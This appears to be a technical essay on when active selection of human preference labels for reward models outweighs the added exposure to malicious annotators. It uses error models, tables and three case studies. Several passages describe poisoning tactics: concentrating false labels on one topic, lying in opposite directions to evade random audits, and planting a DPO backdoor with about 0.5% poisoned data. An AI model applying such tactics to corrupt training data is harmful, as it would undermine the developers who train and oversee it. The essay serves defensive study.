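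Surge AI, an annotation company with a commercial interest in the question, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52%. It would have disagreed with about half if every vote had been a random pick between two answers, so a few careless voters can't explain the result. A difference in taste or in the selection of votes seems more likely, and the result is not evidence of malice.

Careless and malicious votes also affect rankings differently. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of votes with random ones, one model rose five places, one fell five places and one did not move. Their malicious votes moved every target model up.

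Some careless voting habits are easy to correct. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, so Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry model to account for the preference. This works because the left-hand answer can come from any model. No similar correction exists for voters who always favour one company's model, since their votes look the same as evidence that the model is good.

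Malicious annotators are also hard to count because they can behave honestly most of the time. Suppose an annotator labels 200 pairs and lies about the six that concern one product. If honest annotators agree with the majority 75% of the time, the lies lower this annotator's expected agreement by about 2 points. An honest annotator's agreement over 200 labels typically varies by about 3 points by chance, so the liar's agreement rate doesn't stand out.

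Comparing annotators with each other works even worse on open questions. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed students to judge answers to prompts such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the highest of their 20 scores was 0.27, and five were below zero. A developer who removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would lose many honest annotators.

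Arena's figures may not apply to paid annotators, who can gain by answering quickly but may lose their jobs if someone notices. A developer can measure carelessness directly by mixing in pairs with an obvious answer. This check misses malicious annotators who answer those pairs correctly, so the developer has to assume what share of annotators are malicious and test whether the plan still works if the true share is several times higher.

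## Calculating when the savings outweigh the exposure

Active selection reduces the error from having too few labels, but it may increase the error from malicious ones. The formulas below give a rough estimate of which effect is larger. They are original, since no published study seems to give a formula for this trade-off, and they have not been tested experimentally.

### An error model for one win rate

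Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer short answers to long ones on cooking questions, which is a single win rate. With n randomly chosen labels, the expected squared error of the estimate is about

s²/n + (bβ)²

The first term is sampling error, where s² is the variance of one label, which is 0.25 when people split evenly. The second term is the shift caused by malicious labels, where β is the malicious share and b is how far the estimate moves per unit of that share. If honest people split evenly and malicious annotators always choose the long answer, a 10% malicious share lowers the short answer's win rate from 50% to 45%, so b is 0.5.

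With active selection, the expected squared error is about

s²/(gn) + (abβ)²

Each label now counts for g honest ones, and the same malicious share moves the estimate a times as far.

Active selection therefore has the smaller error as long as

n < s²(1 − 1/g) / (b²β²(a² − 1))

If a is 1 or less and g is above 1, active selection is better than random sampling at any budget. If g is 1, as Oh and colleagues' results suggest for some online training, active selection saves no labels, so random sampling is better whenever a is above 1.

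With g = 3 and a = 2, the limit is about 0.22/β², or 2,200 labels at a malicious share of 1%, 89 at 5% and 22 at 10%. The limit applies separately to each estimated quantity, so a project with 10,000 labels spread evenly over 50 unrelated topics has 200 for each. The next table shows the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points.

| Labels per quantity | Malicious share | Error, random sampling | Error, active selection |
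|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 5% | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 2.6 | 5.0 |

Active selection is better only in the first row. More labels reduce the sampling error but not the shift, so a well-funded project gains less from active selection but is just as exposed to malicious labels.

A result from robust statistics supports the formula for random sampling. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, studied how to estimate proportions when some answers are false, as in an election poll where some people hide their true opinion. They proved that the unavoidable error is of order √(1/n) plus the share of false answers, even if the adversary inspects all the data first. The plain average already achieves this order, so another estimator could improve on it by at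 most a constant factor. False answers become the larger source of error once their share exceeds about 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 labels. The break-even share in the error model is 0.47/√n, so it shrinks at the same rate.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, found the same two kinds of term in a much wider class of problems, one for sampling and one for the square of the false share. They also note that nobody can estimate the false share from the data if the distribution of the false observations is unknown, so a developer has to assume a value for β or measure it some other way. Both papers assume independently drawn data, so they don't cover the formula for active selection, which extends the first formula only by analogy.

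### How much of the saving survives

A developer may want to know how many labels active selection still saves once malicious annotators are taken into account. Setting the two errors equal gives an effective saving factor of

g × (1 − (a² − 1)b²β²n/s²)

where n is the number of labels random sampling would use. For g = 3, a = 2 and a 1% malicious share, the results are:

| Labels, random sampling | Labels for the same error, active selection | Effective saving factor |
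|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 196 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 476 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 1,667 | 1.2 |
| 2,222 | 2,222 | 1 |
| 3,333 or more | No number is enough | None |

With 3,333 labels, random sampling has a typical error of 1 point. Under active selection, the malicious labels alone shift the estimate by 1 point, so even unlimited labels can only match that error.

If g is 1.5, as in the main human-label experiment, the effective saving factor at 1,000 labels is 1.05, so the advertised saving is a good guide only for budgets well below the break-even point.

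### What the amplification factor depends on

The factor a depends on where the false labels fall as well as on the selection rule. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a formula for language models that label comparisons in place of people. These models' errors come from bias rather than attacks, but the algebra is the same for both.

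For each pair, let δ be the judge's error, meaning the judge's probability of choosing the first answer minus the human one. Let X be the difference between the two answers' features, and let ω be how many times more often the selection rule picks the pair than the reference sampling does. The pull of the judge's errors on the reward model is then

pull after selection = pull under reference sampling + average of (ω − 1) × δ × X

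The average runs over the reference sample. If the rule picks every pair at the reference rate, ω is 1 and the second term is zero.

Suppose half the pairs are about cooking and half about medicine, and in each pair the first answer is one unit longer. The judge overrates longer answers by 10 points on cooking and underrates them by 10 points on medicine. Under random sampling, the errors cancel and the pull on the length feature is zero. If a selection rule draws 80% of its labels from cooking pairs, the pull is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Then a is infinite, because it divides 0.06 by the pull under random sampling, which is zero.

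Suppose the errors come from liars who falsify only cooking labels. The pull is 0.05 under random sampling and 0.08 under the selection rule, so a is 1.6. If the liars falsify only medicine labels, the pull is 0.05 under random sampling and 0.02 under the selection rule, so a is 0.4. The selection rule is therefore riskier than random sampling when liars target cooking labels and safer when they target medicine labels.

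An attacker who knows the rule would choose the first kind of lie. A more patient attacker could lie in one direction on the pairs the rule favours and in the other on the rest, so that an audit of randomly chosen pairs finds no bias on average. Most annotators wouldn't know enough to do this, but the possibility is a reason to audit the selected labels as well as a random sample.

### Targeted topics

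An attacker who cares about one topic can concentrate false labels there. If τ is the targeting factor, τβ replaces β in the error model for that topic, and the break-even budget falls by a factor of τ². With τ = 5, an overall malicious share of 1% has the same effect on the topic as an untargeted share of 5%, and the break-even budget drops from about 2,200 labels to 89.

In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 labels concerned one company's products and 2% of all labels were malicious. If the malicious labels are spread evenly, the limit is 556 labels, so 500 is just inside it and both methods have an error of about 2.4 points. If τ = 5, 10% of the labels on the products are malicious, and the error is 5.5 points under random sampling and 10.1 under active selection.

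Targeting also explains why the published attacks work with so few labels. *SAFER* (2025), a study of the features that reward models use to judge safety, cites an attack on DPO in which 0.5% poisoned data was enough to plant a backdoor. At β = 0.5%, the error model gives a shift of only a quarter of a point. But a backdoor depends on prompts that contain the trigger, and nearly all the labels on those prompts are poisoned, so the targeting factor is close to 200 and the malicious share on the trigger is close to 100%.

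The overall share is the wrong number to use if an attacker has a narrow goal. The developer should list the topics that someone would pay to influence and calculate the limit for each one, using the share an attacker could reach on that topic. The developer could still select actively on topics that nobody has a reason to attack.

### An attacker with a fixed number of labels

So far, the malicious share of labels has been the same for any budget. If the attacker instead has a fixed number of false labels, cutting the budget raises that share. For example, 200 false labels are 0.2% of a 100,000-label budget, 0.6% if active selection cuts the budget to a third, and 2% if it cuts the budget to a tenth.

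The table applies this to one win rate, with a = 2 throughout. For the last row, g is 10.

| Method | Labels bought | Malicious share | Shift, points | Typical error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Active selection, same budget | 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Active selection, a third of the budget | 33,333 | 0.6% | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| Active selection, a tenth of the budget | 10,000 | 2% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

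Without the false labels, random sampling and the two reduced budgets would all have an error of 0.16 points. A developer who keeps the whole saving as cash therefore multiplies the shift by a × g, which is 6 for the smaller budget cut and 20 for the larger one.

If the developer keeps the budget the same and uses active selection to gain accuracy, the break-even rule reverses. With C false labels, g = 3 and a = 2, active selection is better when n exceeds 4.5C². That threshold is 450 for 10 false labels and 180,000 for 200. A large budget therefore favours active selection if the attacker supplies a fixed number of labels, but random sampling if the attacker supplies a constant share.

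Most real attackers probably fall in between. Someone with five accounts on a crowdwork platform can supply more labels to a larger project, but only as many as their time allows. The developer can influence which case applies by limiting how many labels each person may give. Suppose 500 annotators label 200 pairs each and one of them is malicious. If the developer cuts the budget to 10,000 labels and keeps only 50 annotators, including the malicious one, the malicious share rises from 0.2% to 2%. If all 500 stay and label 20 pairs each, the share remains 0.2%, but the developer still has to train 500 people, which uses up some of the saving.

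The value of b also depends on the attacker. If an annotator always votes for the long answer, half of those votes have no effect on an evenly split pair, because an honest person would have cast them the same way. The attacker in Di and colleagues' model sees the honest answer first and flips only the labels that don't already favor the attacker's choice. This raises b to 1, and the break-even budget against a constant share falls by three quarters, to about 560 labels at 1%. Malware on honest annotators' devices could work like this, but an ordinary malicious annotator couldn't.

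### What quotas add

Stratified sampling fixes the number of labels for each topic before anyone answers, so an attacker can't change how many labels a topic gets. Suppose a project has 300 labels for medicine and 100 for tax. Some early false labels on tax contradict the honest ones, so an active learner raises the number for tax to 300. If the extra 200 come from medicine, the sampling error on medicine rises by a factor of 1.7, although nobody lied about medicine. Fixed quotas would limit the damage to tax.

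Quotas don't control who gives the labels, which makes small groups vulnerable. With three labels per group and a 10% malicious share, the chance that at least two of the three are malicious is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so 2.8% of groups have a malicious majority. In a project with 1,000 small groups, that is 28 of them. This table gives the chance for other group sizes, assuming that annotators are assigned to groups at random.

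| Labels per group | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 0.09% | 2.0% |

When the malicious share is small, the risk falls quickly as groups get larger. Merging three groups of three into one group of nine cuts the risk from 2.8% to 0.09%, but loses the finer distinctions between the three groups.

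These figures no longer apply if annotators choose their own groups, because two accounts are enough to control a group of three. Giving every group equal weight makes this worse, because a small group counts as much as a large one but takes far fewer votes to control. The Hungarian prompts on Chatbot Arena are an example.

Stratified sampling is therefore a good default when the groups are reasonably large and the developer assigns the work. Quotas for rare topics need a minimum size. Nine labels are enough to prevent most accidental majorities but far too few to estimate a win rate accurately.

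### Middle courses

#### Keep part of the budget random

Miller and colleagues found that mixing selection rules reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack and limited the damage when there was one. The error model also suggests that mixing has little effect on accuracy. If the fitted model weights random and active labels by how much information they carry, then at the break-even budget of 2,222 labels with a 1% malicious share, an even mixture has an error of 1.15 points, compared with 1.17 for random or active selection alone.

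Starting with active selection and switching to random sampling once the budget passes the limit also doesn't help much. With 2,000 active labels followed by 3,000 random ones, the error is 0.99 points, compared with 0.87 for 5,000 random labels. The active labels carry more weight, so their distortion persists. It is better to choose the method at the start, based on the final budget.

The random labels are more useful as an alarm. A developer can fit one model to them and another to the active labels, and investigate if the two disagree. With 500 labels of each kind, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 2.6 points. An attack would shift that difference by (a − 1)bβ, which is 0.5 points at a 1% share, 2.5 at 5% and 5 at 10%. So the alarm would miss a small attack on any one topic. It would work better for an attack that pushes many topics in the same direction,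 because the developer could pool the differences. It can't detect a distortion equally large in both samples.

#### Spend the saving on repeat labels

Uy suggests repeated labelling or expert review for uncertain items that may receive unreliable labels. If g is 3, a developer could use a third as many pairs as random sampling would, have three people label each one, and take the majority vote. This would cost the same as random sampling with one label per pair.

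The table shows how often the resulting label is wrong, meaning it goes against the honest majority. In the columns with liars, 10% of annotators always choose the weaker answer.

| Honest preference | One label, no liars | One label, 10% liars | Majority of three, no liars | Majority of three, 10% liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 2.8% |
| 90–10 | 10% | 19% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| 75–25 | 25% | 32.5% | 15.6% | 24.8% |
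| 55–45 | 45% | 50.5% | 42.5% | 50.7% |

On a pair where honest people all agree, voting cuts the liars' effect from 10 points to 2.8. Where honest people split 75–25, voting increases it from 7.5 points to 9.2. Voting strengthens whichever side is ahead, and on closer pairs the liars need only a few honest dissenters to put their side ahead. Repeat labels therefore protect lopsided pairs well but near-ties poorly, and uncertainty sampling selects more near-ties as the model improves.

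Several answers to the same pair also let the developer compare annotators, although that rarely exposes a liar who is honest on most pairs.

Paying for more trustworthy annotators may be a better use of the money. The $13,000 that 10,000 crowd labels cost would also buy 3,333 labels at $3.90. Suppose the crowd has a malicious share of 5% and the more expensive annotators have 0.5%. On a single win rate:

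| Labels | Error, points |
|---|---|
| 10,000 from the crowd, random sampling | 2.5 |
| 3,333 from vetted annotators, random sampling | 0.9 |
| 3,333 from vetted annotators, active selection | 0.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the annotators. The developer in this example should pay for vetting even if active selection saves nothing.

#### Use optimal design instead of uncertainty sampling

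Optimal design limits how far any one label can move a prediction, so its a is probably closer to 1 than that of uncertainty sampling. Suppose that optimal design has g = 1.5 and a = 1.1, compared with 3 and 2 for a more aggressive rule. Optimal design then beats random sampling for budgets up to 1.59/β², which is about 16,000 labels at a 1% share and 630 at 5%. In this example, it saves half as much as the aggressive rule, but its limit is seven times as large. The value of 1.1 is a guess that is not based on any experiment.

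Optimal design is also harder for an attacker to manipulate, because labels affect which pairs the classical version selects only through the estimated Bradley-Terry slopes. Zhao and Jun propose a design that divides the width of each pair's confidence interval by its score gap and minimizes the largest ratio. A pair with a tenth of another pair's score gap needs an interval a tenth as wide to reach the same ratio, which takes about 100 times as many labels.

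An attacker can exploit that division. In the near-tie calculation, a 10% malicious share moved the fitted gap of a 55–45 pair from 0.20 to −0.02. A rule that divides by the gap would then assign this pair about 100 times as many labels, and those labels would confirm the wrong winner. Zhao and Jun assume honest labels, so this isn't a flaw in their proof, but the classical design would be safer with untrusted annotators.

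#### Estimate the bias along with the scores

Du and colleagues propose Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), which accounts for the judge's errors before the developer buys any labels. The developer first uses old data, labelled by both people and the judge, to find features that predict where the judge goes wrong. NAOD then selects pairs whose labels still reveal human preferences after some of the information has gone into estimating the judge's bias. Finally, the developer fits the scores and the bias together, using the judge's labels and a smaller set of trusted human ones.

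Suppose every pair bears on the same score, and the judge may be biased on half of them. The labels from that half only help to estimate the sum of the score and the bias, so all the information about the score comes from the other half. An ordinary optimal design would count both halves and overstate the precision by a factor of two. If the bias could affect every pair, the judge's labels alone would provide no information about the score, however many the developer bought, and only the trusted labels would help.

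In tests on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges and 15 combinations of label budgets, NAOD reduced the average loss in the resulting policy's quality, estimated with a proxy, by 29.1% compared with a matching design that ignored the judge's bias when choosing pairs. It also predicted held-out human preferences better. The gain tended to be larger when the bias was harder to separate from human preferences.

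The method would be less reliable against people who lie on purpose, because a malicious annotator can behave well until the important labels arrive, whereas a judge's habits in old data are likely to continue. Du and colleagues also show that a design that would be better if the bias features were known can become worse when the bias is modelled incorrectly. The set of trusted labels is the part most worth borrowing, because the developer can compare the other labels with it.

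### Three cases

The first case is a company with ten vetted employees who label 2,000 pairs on 20 topics, or 100 per topic. One malicious employee would make β 10%, but most such teams have none. When β is uncertain, the formula uses the average of β². If there is a 5% chance that one of the ten is malicious, that average is 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005, which has the same effect as a constant β of 2.2%. With g = 1.5 and a = 2, active selection is better below about 220 labels per topic, so it is better here, and would remain so unless the chance of having one malicious employee rose above 11%.

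The second case is a project that buys 100,000 labels from a paid crowd on 50 topics, or 2,000 per topic. At a 5% malicious share, active selection is the better choice only below about 40 to 90 labels per topic. To justify it at 2,000 per topic, the developer would need to be confident that the malicious share is below about 1%, even on the topics an attacker would choose.

The third case is open public voting. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that changing a ranking takes roughly a thousand votes, about 2% of the 48,000 that one leading model had. If g were 3, the savings from active selection would outweigh the exposure below about 500 votes, but the measured g for ranking models was only 1.05, which lowers the limit to about 40. Active selection therefore saves very little in a setting where anyone can vote.

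| Case | Labels per quantity | Assumed malicious share | Active selection wins below | Recommended sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted staff, small budget | 100 | 10%, with a 5% chance | 220 to 440 | Active selection, preferably optimal design, with some random labels as a check |
| Paid crowd, large budget | 2,000 | 5% | 40 to 90 | Stratified sampling, with annotators assigned at random |
| Open public voting | 48,000 | 2% | 40 to 500 | Random matching, with limits on votes per person and per type of prompt |

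In the first two rows, the lower figure is for g = 1.5 and the higher one for g = 3. The public voting row covers g from 1.05 to 3.

Random matching wouldn't make public voting safe. Even with random matching, 1,000 false votes in 48,000 would cause a shift of about 1 point, which can be enough to change the order of close rivals. In that case, logins, vote limits and other measures that make false votes harder to cast matter more than the matching rule.

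### Which inputs are measured and which are guesses

The developer doesn't need to measure the variance s², because the variance of a two-way choice can't exceed 0.25. They choose n, and b depends on what the attacker can do.

Researchers have measured the saving factor g, though mostly without human labels. It has little effect on the break-even budget, which for a = 2 rises from 0.11/β² at g = 1.5 to 0.30/β² at g = 10.

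The malicious share β is a guess in every case above, and the formula squares it, so if the true share is twice the assumed one, the true break-even budget is a quarter of the calculated one. The developer can reduce τ by assigning pairs at random. If annotators can choose their tasks, it is safest to assume that every malicious label falls on the attacker's topic.

The amplification factor a is also a guess. The value of 2 is the middle of the range of 1 to 3 that the poisoning experiments on fixed data suggest. Uy's experiments with random errors are consistent with a value near 1, while the planted images gave values of 3 to 6. If liars falsify only close calls and the rule selects only close calls, exposure alone could make a as large as 5, as in the earlier example with 1% and 5% false labels.

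The next table repeats the three cases with other values of a.

| Case | Labels per quantity | Limit at a = 1.2 | Limit at a = 2 | Limit at a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted staff | 100 | 1,500 to 3,000 | 220 to 440 | 80 to 170 |
| Paid crowd | 2,000 | 300 to 610 | 40 to 90 | 17 to 33 |
| Open public voting | 48,000 | 250 to 3,500 | 40 to 500 | 14 to 190 |

The limit changes by a factor of 18 between a = 1.2 and a = 3, but the recommendation for the paid crowd and for public voting does not change. For vetted staff, active selection is clearly better at a = 1.2 and a = 2 but close to break-even at a = 3. Measuring a more accurately would therefore matter most for projects with small budgets or a malicious share well below 5%.

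The error model also leaves out timing. It treats a as constant, although near-ties take up more of the budget as labelling continues. Chen and colleagues also proved that a burst of false labels at the start can permanently mislead RobustCAL. A developer who selects actively should therefore have the most trusted people label the first batches, whatever the break-even budget is.
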